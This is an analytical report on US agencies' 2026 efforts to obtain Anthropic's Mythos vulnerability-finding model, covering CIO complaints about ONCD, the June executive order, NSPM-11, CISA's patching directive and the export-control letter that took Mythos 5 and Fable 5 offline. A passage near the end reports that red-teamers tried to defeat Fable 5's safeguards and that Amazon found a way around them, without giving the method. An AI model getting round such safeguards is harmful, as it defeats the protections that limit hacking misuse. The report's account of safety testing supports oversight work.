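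The complaints about access and direction need different remedies. A CIO can get access only if Anthropic agrees to supply the model and someone in the government allows it. For direction, an office with enough authority has to write down what the agency may do. If every agency had received the model on June 11, that would have resolved the complaint about access but made the need for direction more urgent.

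CISA's experience supports this. On June 17, about a week after the agency got the model, a US official told Defense One that ONCD had still not set clear parameters for how CISA should use it.

Even a CIO without the model had reason to complain about missing instructions, because an office needs time to find reviewers, set up a safe place to run the software and decide which systems come first. Agencies had also been waiting for the promised news since Barbaccia's email of April 14.

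### The "general prohibition"

The harshest account came from a person who described "tremendous frustration" with ONCD. This person said the office had largely kept technology leaders from making their own decisions about AI models while it spent much of its energy on AI policy talks with industry. According to the person, CIOs were watching private companies use the models while many CIOs were "arbitrarily blocked", and there was a "general prohibition" on engaging further with Anthropic.

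Kelley and DiMolfetta do not report who imposed this prohibition, when, or whether anyone put it in writing. Its legality depends on those details. If it rested on the president's February order, the 17 agencies covered by Judge Lin's injunction could not lawfully follow it after April 2. If it was a new instruction to wait until the government had evaluated the model, it may have been lawful, because the injunction lets agencies turn down a product for ordinary reasons such as security. There may also have been no instruction, only a shared understanding among CIOs who remembered the February order and did not want to go first.

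The prohibition was only partial. The NSA was using Mythos, CAISI was reportedly testing it, and Anthropic had briefed agency CIOs in May.

It is also unclear how ONCD could have enforced a ban. Congress created the office in 2021. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) notes an early criticism that the law gave its director many responsibilities but few powers of his own. The director's influence depends on how close he is to the president.

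A former national security official told Politico that top White House priorities went through the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) because Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, trusted its head, Sean Cairncross, so much (*National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is leading the effort to wrangle hyper-advanced*, 2026). A CIO who ignored ONCD probably would not have broken the law, but would have risked a quarrel with the White House over a company the president had publicly attacked.

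### "Zero communication"

Another person told Kelley and DiMolfetta, "Nobody briefed us on [Mythos]," and blamed the frustration on "zero communication on the topic from ONCD." The word "us" suggests that this person works at an agency.

By then agencies had heard something about Mythos from OMB, in Barbaccia's email, and from Anthropic, in the May briefings, but not from ONCD. ONCD had been in touch with agencies about AI more generally. On March 11, four weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, ONCD officials helped lead a meeting on AI for cyber defence, according to a readout from the White House (2026). The readout also described OMB as working with agencies to adopt AI security tools. The White House had encouraged agencies to defend themselves with AI but, by this account, then told them nothing about Mythos, the best-known tool for doing so.

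### Turning to industry

One source who had talked with at least three federal CIOs said several were asking private companies to help them learn about Mythos and protect their networks from attackers who use AI. The CIOs were interested in the model but knew "they can't wait for access". They were trying to install patches faster, learn of new flaws as early as possible and automate more of the repair work.

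This is a reasonable plan for an agency that runs mostly commercial software. If a supplier in Project Glasswing uses Mythos to find a flaw and releases a patch, the agency benefits without using the model itself, provided it installs the patch quickly. The plan helps much less with programs the agency wrote itself or mistakes in its own network setup, because no supplier is scanning those.

Agencies could not easily turn to other restricted models instead. OpenAI had also limited testing of GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work, to a small group of defenders, according to Politico. The person who complained of a prohibition also said that ONCD was holding up decisions about AI models in general.

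### The source who disagreed

Another source agreed that there were frustrations but cautioned Kelley and DiMolfetta that CIOs did not necessarily share the same concerns. Some offices might be more eager for Mythos than others, depending on the maturity of their cybersecurity and other factors. The source said access alone was "not some magical silver bullet", because an agency would still have to validate the flaws the model flagged and decide how to respond.

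The point about maturity is a good one, because an office already years behind on repairing known flaws gains little from a list of a few hundred more. To use such a list, an office has to know what is on its network and have people to test patches. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, made a similar argument to reporters on the day the article appeared. "Nothing's a magic wand when it comes to vulnerability remediation," he said, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). He expected agencies to face "a training curve" with AI.

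But this does not solve the problem of the CIO who has the staff and still cannot get the model. And if validation and repair are the hard part, agencies need more guidance, because those are the steps where a central office's advice could help most.

The same source defended ONCD, saying that people might see the office as an obstacle but that in some cases it had been lobbying for broader access to frontier models (the most capable ones), though its approach "may not be uniform". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that ONCD was arbitrarily blocking CIOs, unless someone else had the final say, as the lobbying suggests. ONCD may have been passing on a decision from higher up in the White House while arguing for exceptions, in which case most CIOs would have seen only the refusal.

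The CIOs may also have received no answer because the White House had not yet decided which agencies would use Mythos. Washington Technology reported on June 11 that top officials had spent the past few weeks discussing whether CISA should scan other agencies' networks with the model, according to three people familiar with the discussions, including a White House official. If CISA did the scanning, many agencies might not need Mythos themselves, and there was little point in writing rules for them before that decision. This would not explain why nobody told the CIOs that a plan was under discussion.

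### ONCD's conduct and departures

ONCD did not respond to Kelley and DiMolfetta, and it has said little publicly about the requests. At a Semafor conference on April 15, Cairncross took a question about agencies seeking Mythos, including the Treasury and Commerce. He replied that his office was working closely with AI companies, the technology sector and industry "to make sure that we do this in a responsible fashion", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Expect more cybersecurity executive orders soon, national cyber director says* (2026). He did not directly answer questions about whether Anthropic should distribute the model widely.

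The question implies that Commerce, a civilian department like the Treasury, was also reportedly seeking the model, although the questioner may have meant CAISI's testing. Cairncross was asked about agencies but answered by listing three groups of companies.

ONCD's meetings also fit the complaint that it favoured industry. In the last week of April it met once with technology and security companies and once with their trade groups, two sources told Axios. However, ONCD needed to talk to the companies that make and sell such models in order to plan for Mythos. It was also discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI before federal, state and local governments used it. Agencies could have treated that framework as a form of guidance, but it would have put the Pentagon in charge of testing models for the rest of government while it was fighting Anthropic in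 court.

Four current US officials and five industry representatives told Politico in May that they feared Cairncross was moving too slowly and lacked the expertise for the job. Before some meetings, his office sent questions that some recipients found poorly informed, including "What is the most effective role for the government?" At some of the meetings, and on some calls with other agencies, he gave a short introduction and then left his chief of staff, Lara Smith, to run the rest.

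A staff shortage caused some of the trouble. Politico's sources said ONCD had roughly three dozen employees, only a few of whom worked on policy, compared with nearly 100 employees under President Biden. Frazier writes that the president's budget included 85 full-time employees, so more than half of the posts may have been empty.

CISA could not easily make up for this. Andersen had joined ONCD's early calls with industry but had little influence on the process, according to a source in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. Another source described CISA as "at the table, not in the game". CISA, which knew the most about civilian networks, was therefore waiting for direction from an office with very few policy staff.

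White House spokesperson Liz Huston defended Cairncross, telling Politico that he was "doing excellent work" and cooperating closely with senior officials and American companies. Both his critics and his supporters described him as smart, personable and the White House's established voice on cyber policy.

Then ONCD lost its two most senior policy officials. In late May, Nextgov/FCW's *Top White House cyber policy official to soon depart* (2026) reported that Alexandra Seymour, the second-ranking policy official, was about to leave. Thomas Lind, the head of policy, gave up his post shortly before mid-June, and Steve Casapulla, an infrastructure security executive at CISA, was to replace him, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (2026). On June 18 Axios still described Lind as planning to leave, so he may have stayed on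 after handing over the job.

Several people also told Nextgov/FCW that morale at ONCD had fallen badly, partly because of misgivings in government and industry about how the office was handling AI, and that more staff were considering leaving. The departures cannot explain the silence in April and most of May, when Seymour and Lind were still in place, but they did make it less likely that ONCD would produce detailed guidance quickly in June. Matishak (2026) reported in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* that Cairncross himself left in November.

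### How far to trust the complaints

All five of Kelley and DiMolfetta's sources are anonymous, and the article quotes or paraphrases only four of them individually. It names no agency that had asked for Mythos and been refused. Kelley and DiMolfetta write of "many" unhappy technology leaders, but the only number they give is the "at least three" CIOs one source had talked to. Anthropic, which would know who had asked for its model, declined to comment.

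Some of the criticism of ONCD may also have come from its rivals. E&E News' *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent and Cairncross had disagreed over who should handle which parts of the response to Mythos. By June 18 the clash had deepened. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Huston said the two men were working closely together. The Treasury had wanted Mythos since April, so its officials had a grievance and a reason to air it, though nothing in the article connects its sources to the Treasury.

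There is still good evidence that guidance was missing. Officials had complained to Politico about ONCD a month earlier, and the official who spoke to Defense One on June 17 described the same lack of guidance at CISA.

On May 13, a bipartisan group of 35 House members asked ONCD to work out who should get early access to such models, for what purposes and under what controls. In their letter to Cairncross, published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), they specifically asked for a way to ensure access for CISA and other relevant agencies. They wanted a staff briefing within 30 days, by June 12, and a written plan within 45. Since they were asking for a framework, they probably did not know of an existing one at ONCD.

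The evidence that ONCD was blocking agencies arbitrarily is much weaker. The claim comes from one person, and the source who described ONCD's lobbying partly contradicts it.

### What guidance would have had to settle

Suppose the CIO's office at a civilian department receives Mythos Preview and a list of 200 suspected flaws that the model has rated high or critical. Half are in benefits software that the department wrote. The rest are in a commercial remote-access product that many other agencies use. The office would have at least six questions. Some come up in the article, and others are inferred from the situation.

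| Matter | What the office needs to know | Does the article raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Whether the CIO may use the model, and who has to approve | Yes, in the complaint about access |
| Systems in scope | Which programs and networks the model may scan | Partly: it mentions how to scan but not which systems |
| Data handling | What the office may show the model, and who may see the results | No, inferred |
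| Validation | Who checks that each flaw is real | Yes, in the "silver bullet" warning |
| Order of repair | Which flaws to fix first | Yes, in its mention of CISA's planned directive |
| Reporting | Whom to tell about a flaw, and how soon | Partly: CIOs wanted faster reports from others, but their own duty to report is inferred |

The first obstacle would be getting permission. Even if Judge Lin's injunction covers the department, the CIO still needs to know whether the "general prohibition" applies and who can lift it. The House members also wanted rules for withdrawing access from anyone who misused a model, and an agency would want to know those rules before it relied on the model.

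Next, the office has to decide what to scan. It could copy the benefits program into a sealed container, as Anthropic's researchers do, and let the model attack the copy, which is fairly safe. Having the model attack the live system would show how the program behaves behind its real defences, but it might also interrupt payments. The office probably has no source code for the remote-access product, and the product's licence may forbid reverse-engineering.

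Data security is a separate problem, because the model has to read the benefits program's code to examine it, and perhaps settings files that contain passwords. Claude's FedRAMP clearance predated Mythos Preview by ten months, so the office would have to ask whether it covered the new model. Anyone who stole the list of 200 flaws would know where to attack. The House members pointed to reports that unauthorised users had reached Mythos through an outside vendor's systems, and asked how ONCD would have such systems secured.

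Someone then has to check the list. If the flaws held up at the same rates as those in Anthropic's May scan of open-source projects, about 181 of the 200 would be real, and about 125 would be as serious as the model had rated them. Another 56 would be real but less serious than rated, and 19 would be false alarms, but reviewers couldn't tell which were which from the list. The rates for a department's own software could be better or worse. At one day per flaw, two reviewers would need nearly five months to check them all. Guidance could at least have settled whether each agency should hire its own reviewers or send its lists to a shared team.

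Agencies got at least a general answer that week to only one of their questions, which flaws to fix first. Andersen said on June 9 that people in cybersecurity had to accept that some systems matter less than others, according to Defense One's *New CISA directive will reshape how agencies prioritize cyber risks, official says* (2026). The directive that CISA (2026) issued the next day requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them put off the rest. Andersen said CISA had been discussing the problem well before Mythos, so the directive was not a reply to the CIOs' complaints, although it would help them decide what to fix first.

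Reporting is harder because the two halves of the list need different treatment. The department can fix its benefits program without telling many people, but only the manufacturer can fix the remote-access product, and every other agency that uses it is exposed until then. If the office warns them all, the details may leak to attackers. The House members asked ONCD to decide which findings to publish, which to share only with the affected companies and trusted defenders, and which to keep in restricted government channels.

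They also asked whether the government should adapt its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies decide together whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work. Mythos made that question more pressing because the NSA had the same model, might find the same flaw in the remote-access product, and might prefer that nobody fix it. The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning and validate flaws. On June 10 that deadline was still three weeks away.

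## June: the orders and directives issued, and CISA's access

The government issued three documents relevant to the agencies' requests in early June: an executive order on June 2, a presidential memorandum on June 5 and a CISA directive on June 10. None of them established whether or how a civilian CIO's office could use Mythos. The executive order came closest. It gave CISA 30 days to help agencies get the most capable models, but it called for guidance to be written and contained almost none itself.

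| | Executive order, June 2 | Memorandum, June 5 | CISA directive, June 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Heads of departments and White House offices, each for a particular task | The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies in their national security work | Civilian agencies |
| Main requirements | CISA directives and guidance, a clearinghouse for flaws, a voluntary review of new models | Faster adoption of AI from several suppliers, with new rules on testing, contracts and training | Patching according to risk, with the worst flaws repaired in three days |
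| Deadlines | July 2 for the directives and clearinghouse; August 1 for the voluntary review | September 3 for a policy on using AI; October 3 for faster purchasing | August 9 for revised procedures; December 7 for the new patching times |
| Using a model such as Mythos | CISA must ease access to "covered frontier models" where appropriate | The most advanced models must reach national security staff "without delay" | No instructions; AI appears as a help to attackers |

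### The June 2 order

Section 2(c) of the order, as published by the White House, mattered most to CIOs. It gave the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, 30 days to release binding operational directives "and other guidance as appropriate". The directives and guidance were to speed up the defence of civilian systems and expand programmes that give defenders better AI tools. They were also to make it easier for agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure to obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

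A covered frontier model is one whose hacking ability passes a set threshold, but that threshold did not yet exist on June 2. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified test and decide where to set the threshold, with the final determination left to the NSA's director. CISA therefore had until July 2 to help agencies get a class of model whose definition was not due until August 1. It could have avoided this problem by treating Mythos as an ordinary security tool, which the passage also covers, but the missing definition gave any official who preferred to wait a defensible reason to do so.

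The order also changed who was supposed to answer the CIOs. In April, Barbaccia had told them to expect news from OMB and ONCD. Now CISA had to write the guidance and was required only to consult those two offices. Some CIOs were still blaming ONCD on June 10. The change did little to excuse ONCD, because CISA was required to consult it before releasing anything and was soon waiting for its instructions.

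The argument over the order in May was mostly about new models, and section 3 settled on a voluntary review. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building passes the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly rules out reading this as a mandatory licence.

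If Anthropic had gone through such a review in the spring, the government could have had Mythos Preview from about March 8, a month before the first companies. It is much less clear that a civilian CIO would have benefited, because the order grants access to "the Federal Government" without specifying which agencies would share it, or whether they could scan their own networks with the model or only test how dangerous it was. The review also came too late for the model the CIOs were asking about, which partners had had access to since April. Anthropic launched its successor, Mythos 5, a week after the signing and almost two months before the review was due.

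The clearinghouse for software flaws looked more useful. The Treasury had to form it by July 2 in consultation with ONCD, the NSA and CISA. It was meant to coordinate different organisations' scans of the same software, find and confirm flaws, decide which to repair first, and distribute patches. That would help a department with 200 suspected flaws and no one to review them. However, the order lists the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure as collaborators and does not mention civilian agencies, so it is uncertain whether an agency's CIO could have sent the clearinghouse a list of flaws. When the plan was still a draft, Axios described it as a shift away from CISA's central role in identifying exploitable flaws and warning about them.

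The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes slightly broader funding plans than the order contains. It says OMB and the government's personnel office would "identify funding opportunities for advanced AI cybersecurity capabilities". The order only requires OMB to check whether existing grant programmes could support applicants who are developing AI tools for detecting flaws. That might help a university or a start-up, but it would not pay for an agency's use of Mythos.

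A nervous CIO could still have taken some comfort from the order, because the president who had told every agency to drop Anthropic in February had now signed a text that favoured giving agencies frontier models. But the text doesn't mention Anthropic or the February order, and the phrase "where appropriate" allows for a refusal. The CIO could not have told from it whether the general policy of access applied to Anthropic.

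### The June 5 memorandum

Three days later the president signed a memorandum on AI in national security, with far more direct instructions on access. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for making the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". It gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt new models from several suppliers.

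The memorandum applies to what it calls the national security enterprise, which includes the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, and any other agency that runs national security systems "or otherwise serve[s] a national security role". It is addressed to the secretaries of the Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security, among others, so it covers parts of civilian departments. A CIO at Energy might have had a presidential instruction to move quickly on the department's classified systems but no comparable instruction for its ordinary office network.

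The memorandum ordered officials to write much of what the civilian CIOs were missing. OMB and a committee on national security systems had 90 days to issue a policy on governing AI in those systems. The Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to produce standard methods of testing AI and baseline security practices, and intelligence and Pentagon officials had the same time to start a training curriculum. Civilian agencies already had general rules on AI in OMB memorandum M-25-21, and the new policy was supposed to stay close to them. But those rules predate Mythos, and a CIO would have had to work out without help how they applied to a model that writes cyberattacks.

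The memorandum does not name Mythos or Anthropic either, but parts of it bring the company to mind. It requires the national security agencies to ensure that no commercial entity can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Emil Michael had raised much the same fear about Claude in his memorandum against Anthropic. If a supplier has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the new policy, the agencies must end its contracts, including subcontracts, as far as the law permits.

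Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each to two senior White House advisers within 30 days. Possible grounds include testing, sharing intelligence about threats, and urgent operational needs. If the administration counted Anthropic as such a supplier, an exception would have been an obvious way to let the NSA keep using Mythos. It is unknown whether anyone used one for that purpose. The memorandum also does not repeat Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" terms. It mostly addresses a supplier's power to switch off or change a system, so a contract that limited the NSA's use of Americans' data could probably have stayed in force.

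The agencies with the best access to Mythos also got the clearest instruction to adopt such models. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported that more AI guidance was expected soon, but the next document to reach civilian agencies was about patches.

### The CISA directive of June 10

CISA released its directive on the morning of June 10, the day the CIOs' complaints appeared in print. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) binds only civilian agencies, like CISA's earlier directives. It tells them how quickly to repair a flaw, based on the answers to four questions:

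- Can someone reach the affected system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attack give total control of the system, or only partial control?

Chris Butera, CISA's acting cybersecurity chief, told reporters that an agency has three days to patch a flaw with three or more of these features, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. If a flaw has all four, the agency must also investigate whether someone has already broken in. Agencies have more time to patch less dangerous flaws, some of which can wait until the system's next major upgrade.

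Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out the recommended investigation steps, which begin when CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue. Within two hours, an agency should decide whether the flaw calls for an investigation and, if so, have a response team working. It should save the evidence in a computer's memory before the machine is switched off, and install critical patches within 24 hours. A report on what happened is due by the end of the third day.

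*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls these timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Verizon data cited by CyberScoop support that view. In 2025, organisations of all kinds fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full repair was 43 days. Butera thought agencies could meet the timelines because so few flaws would be urgent. At one large agency that CISA had analysed, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for an upgrade. AFCEA gives these as figures for federal agencies in general, which overstates the evidence.

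Butera called the directive "an initial step" against the growing abilities of new AI models, Raphael Satter reported for Reuters. CISA warns in its background section that attackers who use AI may leave defenders less time between the release of a patch and the first attack. Neither the key actions in CISA's announcement nor the longer summary in Inside Privacy mentions agencies using AI to find their own flaws.

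The directive is also poorly suited to the flaws Mythos finds. CISA publishes the answers to three of the directive's four questions for every flaw with a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a known flaw. A flaw that Mythos has just found usually has no number, no entry in the catalogue and no patch. The Wiley Rein alert points out that the guidance does not address flaws without a patch, or flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them.

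In the earlier example, a department suspects flaws in its own benefits software and in a commercial remote-access product. The directive works well for the commercial product once the manufacturer confirms the flaw, publishes a number for it and releases a patch. Because the product faces the internet, the department then has three days to fix the flaw if an attacker could automate the attack and take total control, even if nobody has exploited it yet. Until the manufacturer releases the patch, the department has nothing to install. A flaw in the benefits software may never get a public number, and there may be no outside supplier to fix it, so the department has to answer the questions and write the repair itself. The directive gave CIOs a sensible way to rank publicly known flaws, but they wanted to know how to handle flaws that the model had found and nobody outside the agency knew about.

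The directive was at least part of what the June 2 order had called for. Butera said it "expedites and prioritizes the cyber defense" of civilian systems, which is nearly word for word the first task in section 2(c). The directive did not ease access to frontier models, a separate task in the same section that CISA still had about three weeks to complete.

### The plan to have CISA scan for everyone

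Senior officials were meanwhile considering an alternative to giving each agency Mythos. Under the plan, which Washington Technology described on June 11, CISA would coordinate Mythos scans across the government to find weaknesses in agencies' networks, including flaws that outsiders could reach from the internet. There was no sign that anyone had approved the plan.

This could have worked quite well for a CIO whose main complaint was the lack of access. The CIO's office would have received a list of flaws without persuading Anthropic to supply the model, signing a contract or building a secure place to run it. It would not have needed to deal with Anthropic at all, so the reported "general prohibition" on doing so would have mattered much less. Even an agency with a weak security team could have had its systems checked, and CISA's staff would have improved with each scan.

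The White House had its own reasons to like the idea, since one user is easier to monitor than twenty and fewer copies of the model's findings would circulate. CISA also already scans agencies' internet-facing systems through a service called Cyber Hygiene. The June 10 directive requires agencies to maintain that service's access and to confirm every quarter which internet addresses and domain names they have exposed, so CISA would have had a fairly current list of systems to check with the model.

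Scanning from the internet would miss a lot, however. To examine the benefits software as thoroughly as Anthropic's researchers examine a program, CISA would need the department's source code. The published details of the plan don't cover whether the department could refuse to provide it, how long CISA could keep it, or who would be responsible if a test on a live system interrupted payments.

CISA would also have needed a rule for which agency to scan first. The Treasury had been asking since April and had to consider the banks as well, but the agency with the oldest systems might have had more to gain. It was unclear how CISA's scans would fit with the work of the Treasury's clearinghouse, which was also supposed to coordinate scanning. CISA could have run the model while the clearinghouse dealt with manufacturers, or a CIO could have ended up reporting to both.

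An agency that writes a lot of software would also have objected to relying on a central team. It would want to check new code before using it, perhaps every week, and waiting in a queue would be a poor substitute for having the tool itself. A single collection of unrepaired flaws from across the government would also be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Central scanning made sense as a first step for most agencies, but they would still have needed guidance, some of it stricter because CISA would be working on other agencies' systems.

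### CISA gets the model

CISA, which Anthropic had left out of the first release in April, received full access to Mythos Preview around June 10. A US official and a second person confirmed the access to Defense One for its June 17 report, and the official said CISA had received it about a week earlier. On June 11, a White House official quoted by Washington Technology still described access as "imminent" and said that CISA was not yet using the model. The two accounts differ by a day or two at most, and CISA may have had permission to use the model for a short time before anyone there used it.

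Defense One does not explain what "full" access included. In April, Barbaccia wrote about possibly giving agencies a modified version of Mythos, so "full" suggests that CISA got the unmodified version. The model was Mythos Preview, not Mythos 5, which the government had effectively banned the previous weekend through an export-control order.

By June 17 ONCD had still set no clear parameters for CISA's use of the model. The agency had been using it for a week at most, and its staff know how to test software safely without instructions from the White House. But only the White House could settle some questions, such as whether CISA could scan a department that objected, or what it should do with a flaw that the NSA wanted to keep secret.

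Under the June 2 order, CISA had about two weeks left to give other agencies guidance on access to frontier models, but it had no clear guidance on its own use of one.

The timing shows that the White House was willing to let a civilian agency have Mythos before the rules were ready. That weakens one possible excuse for the delay at other agencies, that they needed guidance before they could safely have access. It also gives some support to the source who defended ONCD by saying it had lobbied for wider access. On April 21, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) listed Cairncross, the head of ONCD, among the officials negotiating access for more civilian agencies. How much he had to do with CISA's access is not known.

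### Staff and old systems

The central plan depended on CISA, which had lost about a third of its workforce. The president's budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs, about another quarter of its staff. Axios reported that CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. The agency was planning to hire more than 300 people for critical roles, but Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, said it lacked "the bench strength" to take its usual part in policy discussions. Andersen, its acting director, had told lawmakers in April that its resources were "more limited than I would like".

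If Mythos flagged 200 serious flaws at each of the 14 civilian Cabinet departments, and a reviewer could check one a day, CISA would need about 13 people working full-time for a year, a large but feasible team. The real number of flaws could be many times higher, given that Anthropic's scan of open-source projects had flagged more than 6,000 as serious. CISA also had to help set up the clearinghouse and had just offered to help agencies investigate possible break-ins under the new directive, work that would have required the same experienced people.

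Once the flaws were checked, the departments would still have to repair them. Andersen told reporters on June 10 that AI was no "magic wand", referring to "your technical debt and your infrastructure responsibilities" as well as individual flaws. Technical debt is the work that builds up when an organisation keeps putting off repairs and upgrades. Mythos might find fifty flaws in a twenty-year-old payment system, but if the system needs replacing, the agency still has to find the money and move the data. Andersen said AI would help organisations with some of this, "but it's not going to solve all their problems".

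He was right about that, but it is a reason to plan the repairs rather than withhold the scans, because an agency can't sensibly decide which old system to replace first without knowing which is most exposed.

On July 6, Reuters reported that CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which tests security and runs hacking exercises across government, was using Mythos to scan other agencies' code repositories. *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026), the Reuters story as carried by Insurance Journal, cites two sources who said the team had already found a large number of flaws. This work resembles the central plan, but the June discussions were about scanning networks rather than code. Reuters could not establish how much code the team had covered.

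CISA's staff shortage outlasted its lack of access to Mythos. In late June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said CISA was "about half-staffed from what we need to be" and promised to refill about 600 jobs. Smalley (2026) reported in *CISA head says agency must change quickly* that about 250 recruits were still waiting for security clearances as of September 9.

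## June 12 to 23: the export-control order and the NSA's loss of access

Around the time CISA got Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched a successor, Mythos 5, and a public version called Fable 5. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to bar foreigners from using both. Anthropic could not do that at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. By June 23 parts of the NSA had reportedly lost access to Mythos. CISA kept its access to Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover.

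### Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive areas of biology. It lifted some safeguards for Mythos 5 and offered that model to users who already had Mythos Preview, including the Project Glasswing partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

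An agency that already had Mythos Preview could therefore expect to upgrade to Mythos 5. A civilian CIO without it could in principle have tried Fable 5, but its safeguards restricted the security work that made Mythos attractive. Many users complained that these safeguards were too broad, as Anthropic acknowledged.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal method, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. The company kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and study such attempts.

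Anthropic had notified the government several times that the release was coming, and the government had not objected, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In a Reuters story, carried as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company made the stronger claim that the government had approved the release. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side.

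### The letter of June 12

On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that it had found a way around the new model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

Accounts of the next few hours differ. Dario Amodei spoke to senior officials several times and argued that the problem was narrow. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Both accounts could be true if the request and the refusal fell within those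 90 minutes.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it on behalf of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs his department's export controls. It was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to notify one company privately that it needs a licence for specified exports, effective immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has fairly regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

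This letter was much broader. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, Anthropic now needed a licence to send either model out of the United States, to move it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign person on American soil. The legal term "foreign person" excludes US citizens and permanent residents but includes people on work visas, so the rule also covered some of Anthropic's own staff. The company could apply for licences through BIS's online portal, and the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing or ending it. Failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

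Lutnick cited two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence user or serve a military-intelligence purpose.

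The second ground matches the reason Lutnick gave. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

### How a rule about foreigners cut off American agencies

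The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off any American, in government or outside it. But it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, as five senators later wrote (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

Checking who logs in would not have been enough either, because many companies build Claude into their own tools, which send it requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig warned that even indirect use of such a tool by a foreign employee or contractor could break the rule. If a department had built Fable 5 into a program for reviewing code, a citizen, a permanent resident and a contractor on a visa might all use it, and Anthropic would see three requests from the same account. A single mistake could have exposed the company to criminal penalties, so it disabled both models for every customer that night, including American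 agencies.

That reasoning is convincing for Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It applies less clearly to Mythos 5, which only a limited set of vetted organisations used. Anthropic could have asked each one to vouch for its staff, which an intelligence agency could have done easily. But sorting out access would have taken days, and Anthropic had only hours. Many of the organisations are large companies that employ foreigners, and Anthropic's own foreign employees could no longer access the model they were supposed to maintain.

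Commerce could have prevented the problem by exempting federal agencies and the Anthropic staff who served them. It granted a similar exemption for Mythos 5 in a second letter on June 26, which suggests that it had drafted the first letter in a hurry rather than aimed it at the agencies.

No report names a civilian agency that was using Mythos 5 when it went offline, so the immediate loss to the technology chiefs who had complained on June 10 was probably small. The longer-term effect may have been worse. The government had shown that it could take one of Anthropic's models offline in an evening, which gave any CIO who had worried about a quarrel with the White House over the company a second reason to hold back. The five senators made the same point about customers in general, who might avoid building American models into important work if access could end without notice.

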